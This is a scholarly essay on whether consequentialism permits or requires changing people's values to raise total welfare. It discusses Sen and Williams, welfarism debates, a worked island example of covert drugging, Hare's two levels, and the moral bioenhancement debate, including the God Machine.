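# Does consequentialism permit changing an agent's values to maximise total welfare?

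## What does consequentialism claim, and what counts as changing an agent's values?

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories according to which an option is right or wrong only because of how good its outcome is compared with those of the alternatives. The best known is utilitarianism, defended by Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which makes the greatest total happiness the standard of conduct. Discussions of these theories mostly concern acts such as breaking a promise or killing one patient to save five, but how well lives go also depends on what people want, which can change. Value modification is any intervention that changes what an agent ultimately wants or cares about, from education to directly rewriting a brain or a program. For example, a therapist may help a client stop craving approval, or an engineer may decide what an artificial system will pursue.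 Whether a consequentialist should favour such a change when it would raise total welfare depends a good deal on the form of consequentialism and on what welfare is.

### The parts of utilitarianism

In their edited collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into three claims. The first, welfarism, is that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. The second, sum-ranking, is that one distribution of welfare is better than another if and only if its total is larger. The third, consequentialism, is that we should choose whatever leads to the best outcome.

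Put together, the claims give a short formula. For the outcome of any act, let

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where u₁ is the welfare of the first individual in that outcome, u₂ the welfare of the second, and so on through all n of them. The theory permits an act if and only if no available alternative has a higher W. Suppose one act leaves Ana with a welfare of 4 and Ben with 6, while another leaves Ana with 9 and Ben with 2. The totals are 10 and 11, so the second act is the right one, although Ben loses four units and gets nothing in return. Sen and Williams object that persons figure in this reckoning much as single petrol tanks figure in a study of national petrol consumption. A person's attachments, plans and autonomy enter only through their effect on the u's.

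Someone who dislikes a verdict of the formula could reject more than one of the claims behind it. They could drop sum-ranking and rank outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off, while remaining both a welfarist and a consequentialist. John Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* describes a milder change, the priority view, which applies a function that flattens as welfare rises to each person's welfare before adding up the results, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, criticised utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates eleven claims within the classic doctrine, most pairs of which are logically independent.

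Agents seldom know what W will be. On the expected-value version of the theory they multiply the W of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

expected W = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

The theory then permits an act if and only if no alternative has a higher expected W. In an example from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, because the expected numbers saved are 100 and 75. The same chapter describes a doctor who treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a remedy that kills 99 patients in 100, but this patient happens to recover. The doctor did the right thing as measured by actual W, but the treatment was reckless as measured by expected W. The chapter treats the two measures as compatible, since actual W identifies the act that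 was in fact best and expected W identifies the act that it made sense to choose. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) prefers the expected version because he thinks a criterion should settle whether the agent was justified at the time of choice. Changing someone's values affects the rest of their life, so in practice nearly every verdict about such a change will be based on expected W.

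In a later statement, quoted in Benicourt's *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* (2008), Sen applies consequentialism to every choice, "whether of actions, institutions, motivations, rules, etc." Benicourt disputes Sen's account of what the utilitarians meant by utility, but not the breadth of this definition. That breadth matters here because valuing honesty, or one's children, largely means having certain motivations, and the definition covers the choice of motivations. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, likewise counts "inculcating certain sets of motives" among the things whose outcomes a consequentialist ranks.

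### Permission and requirement

Under maximising consequentialism, an option is right if no other option has a higher W, and wrong otherwise. So if changing an agent's values has a higher W than every alternative, the theory requires the change as well as permitting it. The change is permitted but not required only when it ties with another option for the highest W.

The standard illustration is a case called Transplant. Five patients will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them by secretly killing a healthy sixth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical utilitarianism implies that the surgeon would act wrongly by not operating if the killing would maximise total welfare. Likewise, if changing what a person cares about would produce more total welfare than any alternative, a maximising theory implies that it is wrong to leave that person alone.

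Exact ties in total welfare are presumably rare, so they leave few choices open. Pettit thinks that options may also be "on a par", meaning that they are good in such different ways that no single scale ranks them, and that this could happen even if welfare is the only good, provided welfare has several dimensions. Parity would leave more choices open, but the formula uses a single number for each person and a single total, so it cannot represent parity.

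Some consequentialists soften the requirement. Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is right if it produces enough good. Scalar consequentialists give up the line between right and wrong and say only that some acts are better than others. Pettit, following Mill, keeps the maximising ranking but reserves "obligatory" for the best option when people could fairly blame the agent for not taking it, which they could not do if the burden on the agent were too great. All of this helps with the complaint that utilitarianism asks too much of people who could give away most of their income. It does less for someone whose values are the target. A satisficer will still permit the change if it is best, and a scalar theorist will still rank it first. Pettit's excuse turns on what the act costs the agent, and altering somebody else may cost the agent very little. (It might well excuse a person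 from giving up values of their own.)

### Acts, rules and everything else

According to act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. This is a standard of rightness, and its defenders do not recommend it as a way of making each decision. Golfers do not calculate forces before a shot, even though the laws of physics govern the ball's flight. Similarly, total welfare may determine which acts are right even though people do better by following habits and familiar rules. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. He notes that act consequentialists deny that the rules play any part in making acts right or wrong.

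Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcome; Hooker, a prominent defender of the view, has a more exact formula. Broome uses promises to show where rule and act consequentialists disagree. Both can agree that people ought to adopt a rule of keeping promises, since a society in which nobody could rely on a promise would be miserable. But suppose that breaking a particular promise would have a slightly better outcome. The rule consequentialist holds that keeping it is right because people ought to have the rule, while the act consequentialist holds that keeping it is wrong, even though the agent was right to adopt the rule. A prohibition on tampering with other people's desires could divide them in the same way. *Types of Utilitarianism* denies that rule consequentialism is a kind of consequentialism, partly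 because Hooker defends it by its fit with plausible moral rules and not by any prior commitment to making outcomes as good as possible.

Global consequentialists judge acts, motives, rules and everything else directly by their own outcomes, so they can approve of a motive but condemn an act it leads to. Broome suggests that people ought to care more for those they love than for strangers because lives go better that way, even though this partiality sometimes leads them to do what they ought not to do, such as promoting an undeserving relative. How good it would be for someone to have a value can also differ from how good it would be to give it to them. It might be best for a bitter man to be forgiving, but if the only way to make him so is a drug that wrecks his health, giving him the drug may still be wrong.

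### What the welfare in the sum consists of

To apply the formula, we have to specify what the u's measure. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. According to desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes better the more the person's desires are fulfilled, weighted by their strength. According to objective-list theories, some things, perhaps friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

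Benicourt shows that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all used "happiness" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, and she faults Sen for tracing the desire theory back to Sidgwick. Many later utilitarians moved to desires or preferences, partly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. A man on the machine believes that he has loving friends and an Olympic medal, and he feels all the pleasure they would bring, but none of it is real. If only pleasure counts, his life is going very well. On the desire theory, his life is going badly if he wanted real friends. It is also going badly on an objective list theory that includes friendship.

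Now suppose that someone alters this man so that all he wants is the experiences. His pleasures are unchanged and he still has no friends, so neither a hedonist nor an objective-list theorist has reason to judge his life differently. On the simplest desire theory, his life is now much better, although nothing outside his head has changed. Value modification therefore has a special place in desire theories, because it changes the standard for how well a life is going.

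Few desire theorists count every desire as it stands. A man may want to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is beer. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed counting only informed desires that would survive therapy, and the economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy and malice as well. Sen and Williams argue that people's actual preferences often differ from those they would have after ideal reflection, so a policy that serves the corrected preferences may leave people dissatisfied. An obvious way to close that gap is to change people's actual preferences. Sen and Williams find a similar idea in the economist James Mirrlees, who saw nothing wrong in principle with getting someone to do what would be better for him against his present judgement, in the hope that he would come to accept the altered preferences.

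### Changing a value

The man with the acid also shows how changing someone's values differs from changing his beliefs or behaviour. If we tell him what the glass contains, he loses his false belief and the desire to drink that depended on it, but he likes beer as much as before. If we take the glass away, his behaviour changes but his belief and desire stay the same. His values change only if he stops caring about beer, or about the pleasure or company he drank it for. The distinction is not always sharp, since people often cannot tell which of their desires rest on others, and new information sometimes changes even their most basic desires. People may also have desires about their desires. For example, a drinker may wish not to want beer, and a parent may want to go on loving a child. An intervention can fulfil or frustrate these higher-order desires.

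Methods of changing an agent's values differ in how much they rely on the agent's own judgement. Argument relies on it most, because a person who hears an argument can reject it. Education comes next, since it gives reasons but also works by example and repetition. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a good upbringing would instil moral principles so firmly that adults could break them only with the "greatest repugnance". Institutions educate too. Sen and Williams argue that a society run on utilitarian lines could not treat its members' preferences as a fixed input, since the institutions needed to discover those preferences would also form and alter them. In therapy the client usually cooperates, though some techniques weaken a craving without giving any reason against it. Drugs act chemically on appetite or attachment. Direct rewriting relies on the agent's judgement least, because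 someone alters the neurons or code that embody a desire and the agent simply finds that they want something else.

This order does not rank methods by consent or by how long their effects last. Infants do not agree to their upbringing, whose effects may last for life, while a patient may ask for a drug after long thought and later stop taking it. A method's place in the order matters to an act consequentialist only if it affects the results.

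The target may be the agent's own values, those of another existing person, or those of a mind not yet created. Broome notes that direct utilitarians apply their theory to "character-forming" activities, so working on oneself counts as an act like any other. Pettit observes that it is sometimes right to treat one's future self as another agent, as when a reviewer with a poor record declines a book he knows he would never get round to reviewing. Someone who changes their own values likewise leaves their life to a future self who may not share their projects. Another existing person already has values and may object to losing them.

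A mind not yet made, whether a future child or an artificial system, has no values to override. An artificial mind adds its own u to the sum only if it has welfare; otherwise, its values matter through their effects on those who do. Unmade minds also raise a problem for the sum that the other targets do not. Broome points out that adding a person whose life is good increases total welfare without making anyone better off. A designer could therefore raise W by giving satisfiable desires to a mind that was going to exist anyway, or by making additional minds that are easy to satisfy, and sum-ranking over everyone who will ever live treats the two gains alike. Pettit would resist the second course because he thinks the aim should be to make people happy, not create more happy people, but this reason gives no ground for objecting to the first.

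## Does act consequentialism rule out any way of changing values?

An act consequentialist who also accepts welfarism and sum-ranking cannot rule out any method of changing values in principle. Such a person can say that a method usually lowers total welfare, and of some methods this is probably true. But for any method, however deceitful or violent, there is a possible case in which using it has the highest W, and in that case the theory requires its use. The argument runs as follows:

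1. By the three claims that make up utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher W.
2. For any method of changing someone's values, there is a possible case in which using it produces a higher W than any alternative would.
3. So for any method of changing someone's values, there is a possible case in which using it is right and not using it is wrong.

Step 2 is plausible because none of the three claims limits how much welfare an intervention can produce, or for whom. Even a method that always harms the person whose values it changes would not refute it. Suppose covert rewriting always left its target five units worse off than she would otherwise have been. It would still produce the highest total welfare whenever everyone else's combined gain was more than five units. Step 2 would be false only if the harm were unlimited. The risks of error, mistrust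 and abuse may make such cases rare, but step 2 requires only that they be possible.

In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, a defence of both views, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) says he thinks that ultimate moral principles must apply in every conceivable circumstance, so nobody can dismiss a counterexample just because it is hypothetical. Ng uses this standard against rights. In one of his stories, the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. If everyone exercises a right to make the contract, humanity dies out within about a century. If we may test rights against such unlikely cases, we may also test the maximisation of welfare against them.

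### Three complaints

Sen and Williams describe a moral principle as a requirement to ignore certain kinds of information, which helps show what each part of the theory contributes to the argument. Suppose someone secretly changes what a woman cares about, total welfare rises as a result, and she later finds out.

She might say that nobody may do this to another person, whatever the consequences. She would then be appealing to a constraint, a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would have the better outcome, and consequentialists accept no constraints. Once they know the total effect on welfare, they don't need to know, as Sen and Williams put it, "who is doing what to whom". A consequentialist who gave up welfarism could count the secret alteration as a bad part of the outcome, but would still have to approve of secretly altering one person if, other things being equal, this prevented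 two similar alterations.

She might say instead that she never agreed to the change, or that her new desires are not really her own. A welfarist will count this only to the extent that it makes her worse off. Sen and Williams distinguish between valuing what people choose and valuing their ability to choose. They think concern for autonomy is concern for that ability, and belongs to a quite different approach from utilitarianism.

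On a desire theory, what other people want her to value also counts towards the total. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They deny that his desire about Ms B is more important because it is stronger, since he has a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. Similarly, the members of a congregation may want a woman to recover her lost faith more than she wants to stay without it. If only the strength of desires matters, she has no special say over her own faith.

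Finally, she might ask why she should bear a loss so that others can gain. Sum-ranking counts the size of her loss but not the fact that it falls on her, even if she was already badly off. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Maximising the sum requires giving the wizard more of the income. The disabled person then loses out twice, by getting less money and by getting less utility from any given amount of it. Sen argues that a theory departs from sum-ranking if it gives any weight to how badly off people are, though he does not claim that the worse off should always take priority.

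### A case with five people

Five people live on a remote island. Nora, the only one with medical training, opens a clinic two days a week and spends the rest of her time painting, which she cares about more. The other four would be healthier and less anxious if she cared more about the clinic. They could leave her alone. They could persuade her that the clinic matters more than she had thought, in which case she would open it for a third day and be no worse off. Or they could drug her food so that she stops caring about painting and wants only to treat patients, in which case she would work until she was exhausted and ill.

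| Option | Nora | Each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 6 | 8 | 38 |
| Persuade her | 6 | 8.5 | 40 |
| Rewrite her values covertly | 3 | 10 | 43 |

Total welfare is higher with the drug than with persuasion. Nora is 3 units worse off, but the others are 6 units better off between them. So the islanders act wrongly if they only talk to her.

Someone who finds this verdict unacceptable might blame the adding up, and instead rank outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, a rule known as maximin. That person has 3 if the islanders use the drug and 6 if they do not, so maximin rejects the drug, but it ranks persuading Nora and leaving her alone equally. Leximin, a refinement that Sen discusses, breaks such ties by comparing the welfare of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Here it favours persuasion, since 8.5 is more than 8.

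On the priority view, the drug beats persuasion by 14.38 to 14.11 if the flattening function is a square root, but persuasion wins by 10.35 to 10.31 if it is a natural logarithm. Whether a moderate concern for the badly off saves Nora therefore depends on how steeply the weights fall.

Maximin saves her, but it has serious problems of its own. Ng describes a mother who can either take her neediest child to a mountain resort or stay at home with all five children. If she goes, the neediest child has a welfare of 9 and the other four have 10 each. If she stays, the neediest has 8 and the other four have 900 each. Maximin requires her to go. Sen makes the related objection that leximin is insensitive both to how much people stand to lose and to how many of them lose it. Leximin would forbid the drug even if a million islanders stood to gain from it.

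Sen reports a proof that giving a worse-off person priority over any single better-off person entails leximin in full, if the ranking has to cover every possible distribution of welfare and compare any two outcomes by the welfare in those two alone. Under these conditions, a ranking can't give a worse-off person priority over any one better-off person without also giving them priority over four.

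Suppose the islanders have a better drug. Nora still loses all interest in painting, but she sleeps well and enjoys her work, so her welfare is 7 and the total is 47. Everyone, including Nora, is better off than if the others had persuaded her or left her alone. According to the weak Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for every individual is better overall. Maximin, leximin and both versions of the priority view satisfy this principle, as does every other ranking that can plausibly be said to concern people's welfare, so they all favour the drug.

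So changing how we add up welfare no longer helps. Sen makes the general point that any mixture of utilitarianism and leximin, designed to correct the faults of each, would still use only information about utility. An opponent of the better drug has to deny that Nora's welfare would really be 7 (which depends on what welfare is), that welfare alone makes outcomes better, or that the best outcome settles what is right.

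### Sen's attack on welfarism

The best-known case against welfarism is an example that Sen published in 1979. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) reports it as follows. A poor, hungry person has a welfare of 40, and a rich, well-fed person has 100. If some of the food goes to the poor person, he has 70 and the rich person has 80. The total rises from 140 to 150 and the worst-off person gains 30, so most welfarists will approve. But suppose that the poor person is a sadist, and that letting him torture the rich person, instead of giving him food, would also result in 70 and 80. A welfarist who approves of the food transfer must also approve of the torture.

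Sen concluded that we should reject Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. The principle has the same effect on the island. Suppose a long, honest argument would make Nora as devoted to medicine as the better drug would, and everyone's welfare would be the same either way. According to Pareto indifference, the argument and the drug have equally good outcomes. If an act consequentialist had some slight reason to prefer the drug, perhaps because it took less of the islanders' time, using it would be obligatory.

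In *Equality of What?* Sen supports the attack with an argument from John Rawls, who thought that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others is wrong in itself and gives them no claim to anything. Sen thinks a weaker premise is enough, because welfarism is already false if such pleasures count even slightly less than equally intense pleasures from food or work. He adds that some claims are not about welfare at all. A woman may demand the same pay as her male colleagues because she does the same work, whether or not she is worse off than they are. Nora could similarly object that the decision about the drug was hers to make, without having to show that the drug left her worse off.

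Sen calls welfarism "an extremist position" because it gives no independent weight to anything but welfare. Someone can reject welfarism by giving Nora's consent a small weight of its own, but that is not enough to rule out a method entirely. If acting without her consent were as bad as a loss of 8 units, the better drug would score 39 and persuasion, at 40, would be the right choice. But if the drug raised total welfare to 49, it would score 41 and be the right choice again. To exclude the drug in every possible case, consent would have to outweigh any amount of welfare.

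Ng regards halfway positions about rights as illogical. He argues that if a right is truly independent of welfare, it should hold even when the effects on welfare are disastrous, so anyone who would let it give way must abandon it as a basic principle. This argument does not seem to refute the pluralist view that something can matter independently of welfare and still matter less than a great deal of welfare. For example, someone can value honesty for its own sake and still lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

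### Replies to Sen

Blackorby and colleagues reply that our intuition about torture rests on what we know about its effects. People who survive torture usually suffer for many years. In the example we have to imagine that torturing someone is as good for a hungry man as a meal, and that losing some food is as bad for a rich man as being on the rack. We also have to ignore indirect effects. A government could hardly pass a law that allowed one named person to torture another, and a more general law would have terrible results. In *Welfarism*, Ng (1981) similarly regards the prohibition of torture as a non-basic judgement, which people should uphold because doing so is good for welfare in the long run.

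This explains well why we find the example so repugnant. It does not show that torture would be wrong if the numbers were correct, and by Ng's own standard we cannot dismiss the example for being far-fetched. The explanation also works less well for changing values than for torture. Torture hurts by definition, so it is hard to imagine a case where it does little harm, whereas a drug that makes someone love her job need not hurt at all. Ng adds that people come to value moral principles for their own sake and are disturbed when others violate them, which counts as a loss of welfare. But if nobody ever discovers what the islanders put in Nora's food, only the islanders will be disturbed by it.

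Blackorby and colleagues have a stronger reply, which does not depend on whether the example is realistic. They propose a principle of minimal individual goodness, under which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Someone who thinks the transfer of food is better than the torture has to reject this principle, because nobody is better off with the transfer. If the numbers for torture were 71 and 81, anyone who still preferred the transfer would prefer an outcome that is worse for both people. Anyone who objects to the better drug is in the same position, since leaving Nora alone is worse for all five islanders. Blackorby and colleagues think that a theory without their principle may recommend "empty gestures" that benefit no one and perhaps harm everyone.

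They also prove that welfarism follows from Pareto indifference and two other conditions. The ranking must cover every possible combination of welfare levels and other facts, and it must compare any two outcomes using only the facts about those two. To see roughly how the proof works, suppose persuading Nora openly is better than leaving her alone, and a covert method would give everyone the same welfare as open persuasion. By Pareto indifference, the covert method is just as good as open persuasion, so it is also better than leaving her alone. This comparison uses only facts about the covert method and leaving her alone, so it still holds when open persuasion has different results or is impossible. Secrecy therefore never affects an option's place in the ranking.

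The theorem will not persuade anyone who thinks secrecy is bad in itself, because that person already rejects Pareto indifference. But Pareto indifference follows from the principle of minimal individual goodness, so the objector has to answer that principle. The objector may reply that a person can be respected or wronged without being any better or worse off, so respecting someone can matter even when that person gains nothing from it. The objector could also accept the principle and reject consequentialism. The principle concerns which outcomes are better, and it doesn't settle whether we may use any means to bring about the better one. Someone could agree that the island would be better with the drug and still hold that the islanders must not give it to Nora.

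Another dispute is whether Nora has a right to keep her values. Blackorby and colleagues think that welfarists can accept rights, but only conditional ones. Their example is two friends and a violent film. The man's first choice is that neither of them sees it. His second is to see it himself, because he fears for the woman's character. The woman's first choice is that he sees it, because she thinks it would teach him about the realities of life, and her second is to see it herself.

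Suppose each friend has a right to decide whether to attend. Her right makes her going better than neither going, and his right makes neither going better than his going, so her going is better than his going. But both of them prefer that he goes, so the two rights conflict with the weak Pareto principle. Blackorby and colleagues conclude that a person should have such a right only over choices that affect that person much more than anyone else. What Nora cares about affects the health of four other people, so on this view her right to go on caring about painting is weakest when the others would gain most from changing her values.

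Ng also has an argument for welfarism. He claims that nothing matters morally in a world without beings that can feel happy or miserable. He reasons that if something could matter in our world without affecting anyone's happiness, it could matter in that world too, since he sees no relevant difference between them. He concludes that things matter in our world only through their effects on how individuals feel. But the presence of beings with feelings might itself be the relevant difference. Perhaps consent matters only among beings who can be happy or miserable, but not in proportion to how happy or miserable it makes them.

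Sen and Williams draw a distinction that Ng must rule out for the argument to work. Even if a thing has value only if someone desires or enjoys it, it does not follow that the amount of desire or enjoyment measures its value. They admit it is awkward that, on this view, something could remain highly valuable while the utility it yields shrinks almost to nothing, and then become worthless when the utility reaches zero.

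### The case for making the change

Utilitarians can also defend the change directly. We already alter one another's values, often without consent, and we approve of much of it. Parents teach small children to care about fairness long before the children can consent. A therapist may try to weaken a client's attachment to a violent partner, even if the client resists at first. If Sen and Williams are right that institutions form and alter preferences, the islanders' first option may also change Nora's values. However they divide the food and the work, they will influence what she cares about, so they might as well influence it for the better.

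These examples show that changing someone's values without consent is not always wrong, but they do not show that every method is acceptable. A child who grows up can reject what her parents taught her, and a client can walk out of therapy, but Nora has no comparable way to resist a drug she does not know about. Act consequentialists will answer that this difference matters only if it affects the results. Their opponents deny this, so the examples alone cannot settle the matter.

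Refusing a beneficial change also has victims. Each of Nora's four neighbours would have a welfare of 10 with the original drug, but only 8.5 if they rely on persuasion. The difference might consist of untreated infections and sleepless nights. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody inflicts them. But the five patients who die in Transplant are victims too, and most people still think the surgeon should refuse to kill the sixth.

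In Transplant, the sixth patient loses his life, so he can complain that the surgeon sacrificed him for the benefit of others. Nora cannot make this complaint about the better drug, because she gains a unit from it herself. If the islanders refuse to use it out of respect for her, she is one of the people they make worse off.

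## Do error, mistrust and abuse rule it out in practice?

Many consequentialists would tell the islanders not to drug Nora's food, because in real life nobody knows that a drug will leave its target with a welfare of 7. In their view, changing someone's values without consent almost never maximises welfare. Their reasons concern the side effects of such changes and the sort of people who would make them, and don't imply that the changes are wrong in themselves.

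### What usually goes wrong

To change a woman's values for the better, we have to predict how she will live with the new ones, perhaps for decades, and how everyone around her will respond. Even a moderate risk of error can reverse the verdict. Suppose the better drug produces a total welfare of 47 when it works, but sometimes leaves Nora so listless that the clinic closes and the total falls to 19. If the probability of failure is q, then

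expected W = 47(1 − q) + 19q = 47 − 28q

Persuasion gives a total of 40, so the drug has a higher expected W only if q is below one in four. Mistakes are also easier to correct after persuasion. If the islanders are wrong about what would suit Nora, she can tell them so, whereas a drug that removes her interest in painting also removes her reason to complain.

Mistrust also harms people who haven't been drugged. If one islander talks, the others will start to wonder whether their own food is drugged. If a country's doctors secretly altered their patients' motives, patients would soon start avoiding them.

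The power to change values would also attract people who want it for their own ends. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), points out that an authoritarian regime could use a drug that reliably alters motives to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than getting them to act for the right reasons. He also raises a "bootstrapping" problem, which is that if human beings are too selfish or short-sighted to handle the technologies they already have, it is unclear why we should trust them with this one. We could first build institutions strong enough to prevent abuse, but a society with such institutions might not need the drug.

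Finally, opinion might become less varied. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who worries that protecting civilisation may mean losing too much "privacy, diversity and individualism". People often discover that a moral opinion is mistaken when somebody disagrees with it. A programme that strengthened conventional moral feelings in 1750 might well have left fewer people willing to campaign against slavery. A programme that changed everyone in the same way would spread any mistake it made to everyone, which doesn't happen when parents bring up their children in different ways.

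### Hare's two levels

If these dangers are real, people who try to work out whether to drug a neighbour will often get it wrong, especially when they stand to gain. Richard Hare's account of moral thinking offers a way to allow for this. *Richard Hare*, a profile on a website about utilitarianism, explains that he distinguished an intuitive level, where we follow everyday principles such as not stealing, from a critical level. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, describes the critical level as act-utilitarian. Hare imagined an "archangel" who thinks only critically and a "prole" who relies only on intuition, but most of us need to do some of each.

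A rule against altering people's values without their knowledge is a good candidate for the intuitive level. Someone brought up on it would recoil from drugging Nora without ever calculating q. Unlike a rule consequentialist, a two-level utilitarian can say that an islander who broke the rule and produced a total of 47 did the right thing, though a person with good habits would not have tried it.

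The answer therefore depends on when we should leave the intuitive level for critical thinking. According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought critical thinking necessary when principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that we may doubt whether the principles fit it. McDonough objects that the principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed. This seems right about value modification, since a duty not to tamper with people conflicts with a duty to prevent serious harm in nearly every case that people would dispute.

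According to *Moral Thinking and Common Morality*, Williams doubted that the two levels could coexist in one mind, because he thought we cannot see a situation both from the point of view of our intuitive dispositions and as the archangel would. If a doctor feels that drugging unwilling people is unthinkable, but also regards that feeling as a useful device, the feeling may weaken. The paper replies that people do have both a quick, instinctive way of thinking and a slower one. This makes the combination psychologically possible, but it doesn't show that the doctor's feeling would survive much reflection.

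Allowing exceptions for unusual cases creates a further difficulty, because people who want to override a rule usually say that the times are exceptional. A sensible utilitarian would therefore bring people up to distrust such claims. But this distrust raises the standard of evidence to a level that a claim could still meet.

### The case from catastrophe

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the times really are exceptional. They advocate moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's moral motives by drugs, genetic changes or other biological means. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools and is poorly suited to a world in which perhaps millions of people will soon be able to destroy life on Earth.

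Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu explain this by comparing a life to a house of cards, which falls if we remove a single card. The worst case, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No one could do as much good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. They conclude that we should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside education, although they admit that the techniques are not imminent.

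Persson and Savulescu once argued that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*). They have since moved away from universal compulsion, according to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020).

The stakes could easily outweigh the indirect reasons against changing people's values. If a programme reduced the chance of an event that would kill eight billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting anyone yet to be born. Many utilitarians would accept a good deal of mistrust for that. But the programme's mistakes could do equally large harm. If it made populations slightly more obedient to a reckless government, it might instead raise the chance of catastrophe by one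 in a million. High stakes give us reason to care whether the programme would raise or lower the risk, but they aren't evidence for either.

Harris doubts that the effect would be large. He points out that better motives would not stop asteroids, new diseases or an incompetent person with a dangerous machine. He thinks education and improved thinking are safer. Persson and Savulescu reply that they claimed only that moral improvement was necessary, and that people who know what is right often fail to do it.

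### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

Harris has another objection, which would apply even if the techniques worked perfectly. He takes it from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that a person who cannot choose wrongly does not really choose the good either, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

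Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, answered with a thought experiment. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes the God Machine as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If a man is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone, because interfering with freedom is bad and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. The machine never interferes with a woman who never considers murder, and she behaves well for her own reasons.

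Persson and Savulescu do not regard the machine as moral enhancement, since it blocks decisions without improving anyone's motives. The would-be murderer may wake up the next day with as much hatred as before. The case tests whether the freedom to do terrible things is worth preserving. They think its value is "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the victims. Harris says that freedom may be more precious than life, but he needs to explain why it should matter so much, as Pugh (2017) argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*. A welfarist can explain this only if the freedom makes people's lives go better. It might do so by letting them learn from their mistakes, for instance, but they can learn from wrongs less serious than torture.

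Sparrow thinks that the machine would make people unfree even if it never interfered with them. He borrows Pettit's example of a kindly master who leaves his slave alone but could stop him from doing anything. The slave is still subject to the master's will. This objection is serious but not indirect, because it would hold even if the master stayed kind forever and the slave had an excellent life. A utilitarian can take from the example only the risk that the master will start mistreating the slave.

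That risk is considerable. Harris asked who would regulate the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly. However, they would put the killing and torture of innocent people on an irrevocable blacklist, and the machine would interfere with the members' decision if they were about to remove either from it. They defend this by pointing out that voters can make terrible mistakes. But if the designers drew up the list badly, the assembly would be unable to correct it. Persson and Savulescu also concede that the machine might malfunction, and reply that a God who permits atrocities may be no more reliable, which is hardly evidence that the machine would be safe.

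### What drugs have done so far

Existing drugs can do far less than the God Machine. *Beyond attention* (2026) reports a double-blind trial in which healthy adults took either a placebo (52 people) or one of two drugs that people use to improve their performance, methylphenidate (Ritalin, 49) or atomoxetine (50). They then rolled dice and could earn more by misreporting the results. Methylphenidate reduced dishonesty, but behaviour in a dice game is weak evidence of whether participants had come to care more about honesty, or of how they would behave at work a year later.

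*Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024) reports two studies of lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, in which 41 and 31 participants considered dilemmas about harming others. The drug changed what they chose but not what they judged to be right. If choices can change while judgements stay the same, a change in one is a poor guide to the other.

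More of the debate has concerned serotonin. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied people's aversion to inflicting pain on others and on themselves. According to a later review, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, they found that antidepressants that enhance serotonin function made people more averse to harm, while levodopa, which enhances dopamine, made them less altruistic.

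More aversion to harm may not be an improvement. Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers held back out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to tackle the bomber. It adds that the evidence then available on citalopram, one of these antidepressants, came only from hypothetical dilemmas about harming an innocent person, where people often disagree about the right answer. This reply defends citalopram against Harris and Chan's objection, but it also means that the evidence could not show that the drug made anyone behave better.

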